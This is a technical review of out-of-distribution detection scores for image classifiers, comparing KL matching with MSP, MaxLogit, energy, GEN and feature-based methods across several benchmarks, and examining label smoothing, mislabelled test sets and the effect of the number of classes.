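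However, GEN, the generalized entropy with a uniform reference, also uses only the classifier's outputs and beats KL matching on 10 of the 11 networks. The comparison favours GEN in two ways. Lee and Kang chose GEN's exponent separately for each network using the test sets. They also built KL matching's templates from training images instead of validation images, which lowered its accuracy on the one network where they could check. If validation templates helped every network as much as they seem to have helped that one, GEN's lead would shrink from 2 points to about 1.

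The two strongest scores in the table use the network's internal features. Mahalanobis++ rescales an image's features to unit length and then measures their squared distance to the mean features of each class, taking into account how the features vary within classes. Its score is the distance to the nearest class. VarRatio, which Lee and Kang introduced, also uses the spread of the distances. If d_c is the squared distance to class c, then

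S_VarRatio(x) = log min_c d_c(x) − log Var_c(d_c(x))

An input looks OOD if it is far from its nearest class, or if all the classes are at similar distances from it. VarRatio beats KL matching by 5 points of AUROC and lets through 42% of OOD images, compared with 60% for KL matching. On MobileNetV3-L, a small network, the two methods perform almost equally.

For a ResNet-50 with 2,048 internal features, KL matching needs less storage than the class means and the description of feature variation on ImageNet-1K, but more on ImageNet-21K. With 1,000 classes, its templates take 1 million numbers, compared with about 6 million for the means and the description of variation. With 21,841 classes, the templates take about 477 million, compared with about 49 million. KL matching's remaining advantage is that it works when an operator can see only the classifier's probabilities.

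### Why do MaxLogit and energy fail on some networks?

KL matching beats MaxLogit on five of the 11 networks, by an average of 8.9 points, and loses to it on the other six, by an average of 1.5. The next table gives each network's mean AUROC over the five OOD sets. V1 and V2 are two sets of weights for ResNet-50, and the OpenOOD test uses V1.

| Network | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy | KL matching | Distance ratio |
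|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 V2 | 77.50% | 73.23% | 52.52% | 83.50% | 1,623 |
| Swin-B | 79.33% | 72.05% | 64.05% | 83.28% | 1,603 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 80.34% | 73.73% | 57.40% | 85.36% | 1,123 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 89.43% | 90.29% | 90.38% | 88.96% | 606 |
| DeiT3-B/16 | 81.54% | 78.55% | 75.49% | 84.18% | 486 |
| SwinV2-B | 87.47% | 88.23% | 87.11% | 87.40% | 375 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.60% | 77.00% | 71.95% | 82.82% | 297 |
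| ViT-B/16 SWAG | 86.07% | 88.16% | 87.95% | 86.35% | 189 |
| ResNet-50 V1 | 81.14% | 83.91% | 83.62% | 81.84% | 24 |
| ResNet-18 | 78.37% | 80.82% | 80.56% | 79.22% | 10 |
| MobileNetV3-L | 80.36% | 83.18% | 82.86% | 81.53% | 6 |

The network's design can't be the whole explanation. The two ResNet-50s differ only in how their developers trained them, yet MaxLogit is 10.7 points worse on V2 than on V1, and energy is 31.1 points worse, which leaves it barely better than chance. MSP loses only 3.6 points, and KL matching gains 1.7. The two versions of ViT-B/16 also fall into different groups.

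One possible cause is label smoothing. Ordinary training sets the target probability for the correct class to 100%, so the top logit's lead over the others can keep growing. Label smoothing moves a small part of that target to the other classes. With 1,000 classes and a smoothing level of 10%, the target is about 90% for the correct class and 0.01% for each of the others. The loss is then lowest when the lead is log(9,001), or 9.1, and a larger lead increases it.

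Capping the top logit's lead over the others would hurt the energy score most. Suppose every image's logits average zero. An image that meets the smoothed target has a top logit of 9.1 and an energy of 9.2. An image with 1,000 equal logits has a top logit of 0 but an energy of 6.9, because energy sums over all the classes. The most and least confident predictions therefore differ by 9.1 in MaxLogit but only 2.3 in energy. If the average logit also varies between images, a difference of 2.3 in that average is enough to reverse the energy ranking. MSP and KL matching don't depend on the average logit.

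This matches the order of the losses on ResNet-50 V2, but it doesn't prove that label smoothing caused them. A training recipe can include many other changes, and the argument doesn't explain why MSP also got worse. Lee and Kang's CIFAR-100 networks provide some indirect support. They trained these without label smoothing or mixup (training on blends of two images and their labels), because both change the arrangement of a network's features. Energy did not collapse on any of the six designs and beat MSP on all of them. But these networks also have fewer classes and take much smaller images.

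Mixup on its own seems a less likely cause. Zhang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained with RegMixup, which adds blended images to the ordinary ones. They did not report plain energy for it, but they did report ReAct, which limits unusually large activations before computing an energy score. With RegMixup, ReAct's AUROC changed only from 77.38% to 77.68% on near-OOD and from 93.67% to 92.45% on far-OOD. But on ResNet-50 V2, ReAct did almost as badly as energy, averaging 54.3% in Lee and Kang's test.

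An operator could check the ratio in the last column of the table, without OOD data, as a possible warning sign that MaxLogit and energy will do badly. The ratio is the average variance of an image's distances to the classes, divided by its average distance to the nearest class, both measured on training images. A high ratio means that images lie close to one class and at widely varying distances from the rest. Lee and Kang computed it for a different purpose, to transfer a constant from one network to another. MaxLogit and energy do worst on the three networks with a ratio above 1,100. The pattern is much weaker among the other eight. MaxLogit works well on ConvNeXtV2-B, with a ratio of 606, and less well on ViT-B/16, with 297. Eleven networks are too few to set a cut-off, but a very high ratio is a reason to prefer KL matching or GEN to the logit scores.

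### Good at the top of the ranking, poor at the bottom

On CIFAR-100, KL matching has a weakness that AUROC only partly reflects. Lee and Kang trained each of their six designs three times and tested them on six OOD sets: CIFAR-10, small photographs of other objects, handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

| Score | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD | AUROC, six sets | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
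| MSP | 78.06% | 74.95% | 75.99% | 82.05% |
| KL matching | 77.82% | 75.98% | 76.59% | 79.96% |
| MaxLogit | 78.62% | 76.84% | 77.43% | 80.71% |
| Energy | 78.53% | 76.98% | 77.49% | 80.66% |
| GEN | 78.94% | 77.19% | 77.77% | 80.63% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 75.38% | 81.23% | 79.28% | 73.33% |
| VarRatio | 76.54% | 82.84% | 80.74% | 72.76% |

The five scores that use only the classifier's outputs have AUROCs within 2 points of one another. KL matching ranks fourth of the five by AUROC, but it has the lowest FPR95.

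*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* seems to contradict this. In its CIFAR-100 results, KL matching has by far the worst FPR95 of the three scores below.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.60% | 57.40% |
| MaxLogit | 80.14% | 56.31% |
| KL matching | 76.34% | 73.73% |

This is probably because the two papers use FPR95 to mean different things. The AUROC values for MSP and KL matching in *Revisiting Logit Distributions* match the near-OOD and far-OOD averages published by Zhang and colleagues to within 0.02 points. They are almost certainly the same measurements, although one paper lists the network as a ResNet-50 and the other as a ResNet-18. Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD. *Revisiting Logit Distributions* defines FPR95 the other way round, but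 its figures probably follow Zhang and colleagues' definition. Its ImageNet test also uses OpenOOD's five OOD sets and a ResNet-50, so it should not count as a separate check on KL matching either.

If so, the results are consistent. KL matching does well when a high threshold flags only the most unusual predictions, but badly when the threshold must be low enough to catch nearly every OOD image. The templates may also explain part of the difference. OpenOOD has only 1,000 ID validation images for CIFAR-100, or about 10 per class, while Lee and Kang used the training set, which has 500 per class.

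The formula explains why low scores are less informative. In the four-class example, the fire engine template has 96% on its own class. An ID photograph that the classifier labels "fire engine" with complete certainty scores 0.041. If an OOD image gets the same label with a probability of 98%, and the other three classes share the rest equally, it scores only 0.007 because its prediction is closer to the template. A threshold low enough to catch the OOD image, below 0.007, also flags every fire engine that the classifier recognises with certainty. MSP ranks the two images correctly because the ID photograph has the higher maximum probability.

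The same pattern appears on ResNet-50 V1. On SSB-hard, KL matching has an AUROC 2.5 points lower than MSP, but when both accept 95% of ID images, KL matching accepts 82.7% of OOD images and MSP accepts 85.0%. This rate (FPR95) is lower for KL matching on all five OOD sets. KL matching is therefore better suited to a system that must keep false alarms rare than to one that must catch almost all OOD images.

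*Revisiting Logit Distributions* also proposes a score of its own, LogitGap, which needs no templates. It is the average difference between the top logit and each of the others:

LogitGap(x) = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_j (z_top − z_j) = (K/(K − 1)) (z_top − mean(z))

LogitGap is the top logit's height above the average logit, up to a constant factor, so an operator could compute it from the probabilities alone, as with KL matching. The paper's recommended version uses only the largest logits, by default the top 20% on data sets with many classes, because the smallest ones add noise.

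On CIFAR-100, LogitGap had an AUROC of 80.28%, about 4 points above KL matching but 0.14 above MaxLogit. Its lead over MaxLogit was larger with CLIP. With the 1,000 ImageNet class names and three OOD sets, LogitGap averaged 79.2%, compared with 77.0% for MaxLogit and 77.2% for MCM, the softmax score for CLIP.

The paper also proves that LogitGap's false positive rate is no higher than MCM's if MCM's temperature is above 2(K − 1), which is 1,998 for ImageNet. At temperatures this high, MCM ranks images almost exactly as LogitGap does, by how far the top logit is above the average, so the proof is of little use for comparing them at the temperatures people use.

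### OOD sets that contain ID objects

Differences of one or two points between scores may also reflect errors in the test sets. Bitterwolf and colleagues, who found ID objects in SSB-hard and Textures, also inspected other OOD sets that researchers use with ImageNet-1K.

| OOD set | Images that are really ID |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |

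Some errors affect whole categories. Places has a hayfield category, for example, and hay is an ImageNet-1K class. Most of its underwater scenes show coral reefs or scuba divers, which are also ImageNet-1K classes. Other errors affect single images, such as a photograph of a table knife that also shows a plate, or a "striped" texture image that shows a zebra.

The Places set in this check contains 50 scene categories that Huang and Li chose because they seemed to be missing from ImageNet-1K. Hendrycks and colleagues originally used the wider Places365 collection as an OOD set, so MaxLogit's 4-point lead over KL matching there is weak evidence. The error rate for Species affects the tests of PEPR because most of the OOD sets in those tests came from Species. The largest Species group, fungi, mostly overlaps with the ImageNet-1K class "mushroom".

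Bitterwolf and colleagues also measured how much these errors distort results. They removed the mislabelled ID images from their samples of four sets and retested a Vision Transformer with MSP and the original Mahalanobis distance. This made both detectors' results much better and widened the Mahalanobis distance's lead over MSP. On Species, they report that FPR95 improved by 25.6% for MSP and 33.2% for the Mahalanobis distance.

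On SSB-hard, KL matching's AUROC in Lee and Kang's results averages 71.8%, compared with 73.4% for MSP, and it scores lower than MSP on eight of the 11 networks. On NINCO, which is a cleaner test because Bitterwolf and colleagues checked every image, KL matching averages 82.8%, compared with 81.0% for MSP, and scores higher on nine of the 11. These differences cancel out in the near-OOD average, so the two methods look equal there. Mislabelled images in SSB-hard may not be the only reason for the reversal, since the two sets also contain different kinds of objects.

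Even on NINCO, KL matching is not the best method. GEN averages 84.5% and VarRatio 87.5%, while MaxLogit averages only 79.0% because it does badly on five networks.

### Photographs selected to fool a classifier

ImageNet-O is a special case because its creators chose its 2,000 images to be hard. They started with ImageNet-21K images outside the 1,000 classes and kept those that a ResNet-50 trained on 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes labeled confidently.

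This selection directly targets confidence scores. If every selected image has a higher MSP than 90% of ID images, the AUROC of MSP can't exceed 10%, however well MSP works on images that weren't selected this way. An AUROC below 50% on such a set therefore results from the selection and doesn't mean that the score is worse than guessing on OOD images in general. The errors in the set have a smaller effect. If the 20.2% of images that are really ID score like ordinary ID images, a perfect detector gets an AUROC of about 90%.

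KL matching offers only partial protection, because it can flag a completely certain prediction only if the classifier is usually less confident when it predicts that class.

The ImageNet-O images were selected to fool a ResNet-50, which should matter less for a network that makes different mistakes. The CLIP results in *Revisiting Logit Distributions* fit this. The AUROC of MaxLogit was 77.9% on ImageNet-O and 74.4% on NINCO, and that of MCM was 79.5% and 73.6%. Both scores therefore detected the ImageNet-O images better than the NINCO images, whose selection did not depend on any classifier's confidence.

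### Simple synthetic images and altered photographs

Detectors can also fail on images that people find trivially easy. Along with NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues published a set of synthetic images that they call "OOD unit-tests". These don't resemble photographs, but some could occur in practice, such as when a camera fails. Many detectors did poorly on them, especially ones that work well on photographs.

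The original blob and noise results suggest why no score is reliable here. If a network makes nearly the same prediction for all synthetic images of one kind, a detector will tend to accept or reject them all. With KL matching, the outcome depends on which class the network predicts. If the network confidently labels a blank image as a class with high average confidence, the image's score is close to zero, and the detector can then accept every similar image. Another network may split its probability between two unrelated classes, in which case the detector will reject all of these images.

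An operator can easily find this kind of failure by generating blank, noisy and striped images and scoring them, then add a separate rule for any kind that the detector accepts. A good average AUROC on photographs can't replace this check, because it doesn't measure how the detector handles inputs that none of the photograph sets contain.

Detectors can also make the opposite error and reject images of ID classes. Zhang and colleagues added three kinds of ID images to their ImageNet-1K test: photographs with blur and other corruptions, artistic renditions such as paintings and toys, and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. A good detector should accept them all, because they show ImageNet-1K classes. Adding them lowered the near-OOD AUROC of most detectors by more than 10 points, and MSP's fell from 76.0% to 60.8%.

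KL matching can make the same error if its templates come only from ordinary photographs. A painting of a husky may produce a prediction unlike any template, and the detector will then flag it even though husky is one of the classes. An operator who expects paintings can include some in the held-out set when building the templates, but the one average per class then has to cover both paintings and photographs.

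## Do class-distribution scores hold up as classes are added?

KL matching seems to improve relative to MSP as the number of classes grows. In the OpenOOD tests, its AUROC is 8 to 9 points below MSP's with 10 classes and slightly above it with 1,000. But those classifiers also differ in their images, accuracy and OOD sets. When researchers changed only the labels on one set of images, going from 20 classes to 100 changed the AUROC of both scores by less than a point.

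A clean test would change only the number of classes, K, and keep the image source, training recipe and OOD set the same. Huang and Li's class-count experiment came close, but it included only MSP among the scores computed from an ordinary softmax.

### The same images with 20 or 100 labels

CIFAR-100 labels each image with one of 100 narrow classes and one of 20 broad classes, each of which combines five narrow ones. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, trained classifiers on each set of labels, using the same 50,000 images. They trained three network designs three times each and saved two versions from each run, which gave 18 classifiers per set of labels. They used the same seven OOD sets for all the classifiers, including digits, textures, satellite images and food.

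For each score, the table gives the median AUROC over the OOD sets with whichever of the 18 classifiers that score performed best on. In the last column, 40% of the training labels for the 100 classes were wrong.

| Score | 20 classes | 100 classes | Change | 100 classes, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.51% | 79.85% | −0.66 | 70.92% |
| KL matching | 79.37% | 79.58% | +0.21 | 71.52% |
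| GEN | 82.69% | 81.34% | −1.35 | 73.40% |
| MaxLogit | 82.66% | 81.45% | −1.21 | 73.64% |
| Energy | 82.74% | 81.41% | −1.33 | 73.65% |
| GradNorm | 69.29% | 70.95% | +1.66 | 65.65% |

Increasing the number of classes fivefold made little difference to any score. KL matching was 1.1 points behind MSP with fewer classes, and most of that gap disappeared with more. But differences of about a point could easily be chance, because each figure comes from the best of 18 classifiers, as judged on the test data.

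Long and colleagues found that finer labels help a network detect more differences but also spread its probability over similar classes. These two effects may roughly cancel here, but they might not with 1,000 classes or with OOD images that closely resemble the ID classes, unlike most images in these OOD sets.

The wrong labels, which came from people who had labelled the images online, hurt detection far more than the extra classes did. With K fixed at 100, they lowered the results of every score except GradNorm by about 8 or 9 points. Detection can also be poor when K is small. On the same OOD sets, the best result for KL matching with a classifier for 14 types of clothing was 77.3%, lower than with 100 CIFAR classes.

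### From 10 classes to 1,000

Zhang and colleagues tested MSP, MaxLogit, energy and KL matching, but not GEN, on four ID sets. Each cell below gives the AUROC on near-OOD sets, then on far-OOD sets.

| ID set | Classes | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy | KL matching | KL matching minus MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 88.0 / 90.7 | 87.5 / 91.1 | 87.6 / 91.2 | 79.2 / 82.7 | −8.8 / −8.1 |
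| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 81.1 / 79.7 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 76.6 / 76.2 | −3.7 / −1.5 |
| ImageNet-200 | 200 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 82.9 / 91.1 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 80.8 / 88.5 | −2.6 / −1.6 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 76.0 / 85.2 | 76.5 / 89.6 | 75.9 / 89.5 | 76.6 / 87.6 | +0.6 / +2.4 |

ImageNet-200 is a subset of 200 ImageNet-1K classes, and the two share their OOD sets, so they make the closest comparison in the table. From 200 to 1,000 classes, KL matching's AUROC fell less than MSP's, by 4.1 points versus 7.3 on near-OOD sets and by 0.9 versus 4.9 on far-OOD sets. GradNorm uses the uniform distribution as its reference, and its AUROC rose by 0.2 points on near-OOD sets and 6.0 on far-OOD sets.

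From ImageNet-200 to ImageNet-1K, the average gap between KL matching and MSP over the five OOD sets changed by 3.7 points, but the networks also differed. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for ImageNet-200 and downloaded a larger ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. The training recipe alone can change the gap by more than 3.7 points. In Lee and Kang's tests, KL matching led MSP by 0.7 points on one set of ResNet-50 weights and by 6.0 on another, with the same 1,000 classes.

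*OpenOOD*, an earlier version of the benchmark, covers a few more values of K. In it, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained networks on some of the classes in a data set and used the remaining classes as OOD inputs, so the ID and OOD images came from the same source.

| Source of images | ID classes | MSP | KL matching | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6 | 96.2% | 85.4% | −10.8 |
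| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 85.3% | 73.7% | −11.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 73.0% | 69.4% | −3.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 81.0% | 77.4% | −3.6 |

They ran each method only once, so the exact differences are uncertain. KL matching again did worst with very few classes, but on ImageNet-1K it beat MSP by 4.9 points on near-OOD and 6.9 on far-OOD. Those leads are larger than in the later version, perhaps partly because the near-OOD group included ImageNet-O, whose creators selected images that a classifier labelled confidently.

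### Why KL matching does badly with few classes

A shortage of template data can't explain KL matching's poor results on CIFAR-10. OpenOOD has about 100 held-out images per class for building templates on CIFAR-10, compared with 10 on CIFAR-100 and 5 on ImageNet-1K, yet KL matching trails MSP most on CIFAR-10.

A more likely cause is that KL matching penalizes completely certain predictions. If a CIFAR-10 template gives its own class 97% probability, a prediction that gives the class between 92% and 100% can score as more normal than a completely certain one. An accurate ten-class network is almost certain about most ID images, so OOD images with predictions in this range can score as more normal than a large share of ID images.

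With 1,000 classes, the penalty still exists, but fewer ID images will probably get near-certain predictions. There are also many more ways to divide the remaining probability, so an OOD image is less likely to match a template by chance. Both changes should help KL matching relative to MSP.

The gap also depends on the set-up. Lee and Kang found that KL matching slightly outperformed MSP on CIFAR-100, where they used different networks and far more images for each template.

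### How much of the decline comes from accuracy?

Classifiers with more classes usually make more mistakes, and confidence scores are poor at separating misclassified ID images from OOD images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested 20 detectors on this task, using 396 classifiers with different designs, data sets and label quality. MSP had a median AUROC of about 50%, no better than chance. Only four detectors, all of which use the network's internal features, reached 60%, and none of the others exceeded 55%.

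The overall AUROC is an average of two parts, weighted by the classifier's accuracy a:

AUROC = a × AUROC(correct ID vs OOD) + (1 − a) × AUROC(misclassified ID vs OOD)

If MSP always has an AUROC of 90% on correctly classified images and 50% on misclassified ones, we can predict its near-OOD results in OpenOOD from the classifier's accuracy alone.

| ID set | Accuracy | Predicted AUROC | Measured AUROC |
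|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.3% | 80.9% | 80.3% |
| ImageNet-200 | 86.4% | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.2% | 80.5% | 76.0% |

The 90% was chosen to fit CIFAR-10, so the match in the first row is not evidence that it works. But the same value gives predictions close to the measured results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. It correctly predicts that MSP does better with 200 ImageNet classes than with 100 CIFAR classes, while a rule that more classes make MSP worse would predict the opposite.

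Accuracy depends partly on K, because adding similar classes can make a classifier less accurate. Still, an operator should probably look at the error rate before the number of classes when judging whether MSP will work.

KL matching follows a different pattern. If it also had an AUROC of 50% on misclassified images, its near-OOD results would imply an AUROC of about 81% on correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and 84% to 86% on the other three sets. Its weakness on CIFAR-10 would then come mainly from images that the network classifies correctly, which is consistent with the penalty for certainty.

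### The same OOD set can change its meaning

OOD detection on ImageNet-1K is 4.5 points worse than accuracy predicts. Mislabelled images in the OOD sets could explain the gap. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that 41.6% of SSB-hard images show an object from one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Many of these images are OOD for an ImageNet-200 classifier, which has only 200 of those classes. If the objects are spread evenly over the classes, only about 8% of SSB-hard images are mislabelled as OOD for ImageNet-200.

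If the mislabelled images score like ordinary ID images, the predicted near-OOD AUROC becomes 83.1% for ImageNet-200 and 74.1% for ImageNet-1K, compared with measured values of 83.3% and 76.0%. Accuracy and label errors could therefore explain the entire drop in MSP's AUROC between the two sets. They don't explain why KL matching overtakes MSP, because such errors would shrink the gap between two scores but not reverse it.

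Even an OOD set with no errors can become harder as K grows, because the added ID classes can be closer to its images. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, measures closeness by the distance between two classes in a hierarchy such as species, genus and family, assuming that related classes look alike. Suppose each genus has five species and a classifier is trained on a random selection of all species. If it is trained on 1% of them, an unknown species has a 4% chance of sharing its genus with a training species. If it is trained on half, the chance is 94%.

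The experiment with broad and narrow CIFAR-100 labels avoids this problem because the training images cover the same objects under both sets of labels. Keeping the OOD images fixed doesn't solve the problem in experiments that add new kinds of object, including the one by Huang and Li.

### Between 7 and 324 classes with one camera

For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) photographed more than 3.1 million small objects as they fell through an industrial sorting machine. All the images have the same blue background and come from the same camera. A manual check of 63,936 images found 25 with an unexpected object, so mislabelled images should hardly affect the results.

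They defined four tasks. Each has its own near-OOD set, made up of food classes that the classifier did not learn.

| ID classes | Number | Training images per class | Accuracy, ResNet-18 | Near-OOD classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almond products | 7 | 1,300 | 95.5% | 380 |
| Wheat varieties | 12 | 6,900 | 94.7% | 375 |
| Seeds and kernels | 29 | 12,600 | 96.4% | 358 |
| Undamaged foods | 324 | 900 | 94.3% | 63 |

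These tasks show that K is a poor guide to difficulty. Untrained people can't reliably tell the wheat varieties apart, and the network was less accurate on those 12 classes than on 29 kinds of seed and kernel. It did about as well on 324 foods, with roughly an eighth as many images per class.

Three other OOD groups were the same for every task: non-food objects such as glass and stones, photographs from public data sets, and synthetic images. Krumpl and colleagues report that detection improved overall for all 22 methods as the number of classes grew, and suggest that the uniform background and the mix of fine and coarse classes helped. Huang and Li found the opposite trend for MSP.

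This is evidence that more classes don't necessarily harm detection, especially because accuracy stayed between 94% and 97%. But the task with 324 classes also covers a much wider range of foods and has about 31 times as many training images in total as the almond task. The amount of data matters, because both accuracy and detection got worse when the researchers cut the almond training set.

The near-OOD sets also changed as classes were added, which should make detection harder. In the almond task, the near-OOD set includes nearly every other food, while in the 324-class task it consists of damaged items, nut shells and substandard products, many of which closely resemble an ID class.

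Krumpl and colleagues ran all four tasks on two network designs. For these designs, they plot the detection error rates for each task but give numbers only for averages over the tasks. The averages below cover both designs and all four OOD groups. The last two columns give the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% or 99% of ID images.

| Score | AUROC | OOD accepted, 95% of ID | OOD accepted, 99% of ID |
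|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 75.19% | 54.42% | 71.02% |
| MaxLogit | 75.51% | 54.20% | 71.62% |
| KL matching | 80.92% | 53.98% | 71.97% |
| MSP | 81.12% | 62.26% | 81.45% |
| GEN | 82.38% | 50.17% | 68.39% |
| GRAM | 95.51% | 13.98% | 23.47% |

KL matching and MSP have almost the same AUROC, but when the detector accepts 95% of ID images, the share of OOD images it also accepts is 8 percentage points lower with KL matching. KL matching showed the same strength on ImageNet-1K. Food-sorting machines usually use a similarly lenient threshold, because rejecting even 5% of good food is too wasteful.

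GEN performs slightly better than both, although the set-up favours it. The researchers tuned GEN's two constants on a separate OOD set and built KL matching's templates from training images, which may have made the templates too confident.

MaxLogit and energy fall behind mostly on the public photographs and synthetic images, where both average about 69%. Results on these images vary widely. On the public photographs, MaxLogit's AUROC has a standard deviation of 31 points across tasks, designs and runs, compared with 16 for KL matching. Its average is therefore a poor predictor of how it would do on any one of these classifiers.

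In Krumpl and colleagues' tests, GRAM, which compares patterns in several layers of the network with those in the training images, far outperformed every score that uses only the outputs. But in the OpenOOD test on ImageNet-1K, its AUROC on near-OOD was 61.7%, well below that of MSP. Krumpl and colleagues used a modified version of GRAM, but they also found that the features of their images form tighter clusters than those of ImageNet photographs, which suits detectors like GRAM. The kind of image therefore seems to matter more here than the number of classes.

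### Beyond 1,000 classes

The results for KL matching and GEN stop at 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues used their Species images to test networks with about 10,000 classes, but they reported results only for MSP and MaxLogit, and both did poorly.

Large label spaces arise in practice. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 90% of Earth's species are unknown. An insect classifier trained on thousands of species could still regularly be given images of species that were not in its training data.

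The trend up to 1,000 classes gives some reason to expect KL matching to keep outperforming MSP beyond that, but its templates become harder to estimate as the number of classes grows. GEN doesn't use templates, though its usual cut-off of 100 classes may not suit a classifier with 10,000.

Darrin and colleagues tested text generators that choose among tens of thousands of tokens, and found that the uniform reference beat MSP and energy. This gives only indirect support to scores like GEN, because the detector in their tests averages many predictions over a whole output, while an image classifier makes one prediction per image.

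Researchers could test part of the effect of adding classes without training a new network. They could take a network with 10,000 classes and add up the probabilities within groups of related classes to get predictions over 1,000 or 100 broader classes. Comparing the scores at each level on the same ID and OOD images would measure how much spreading probability over similar classes hurts detection. To measure how training on finer labels affects detection, they would have to retrain the network at each level.
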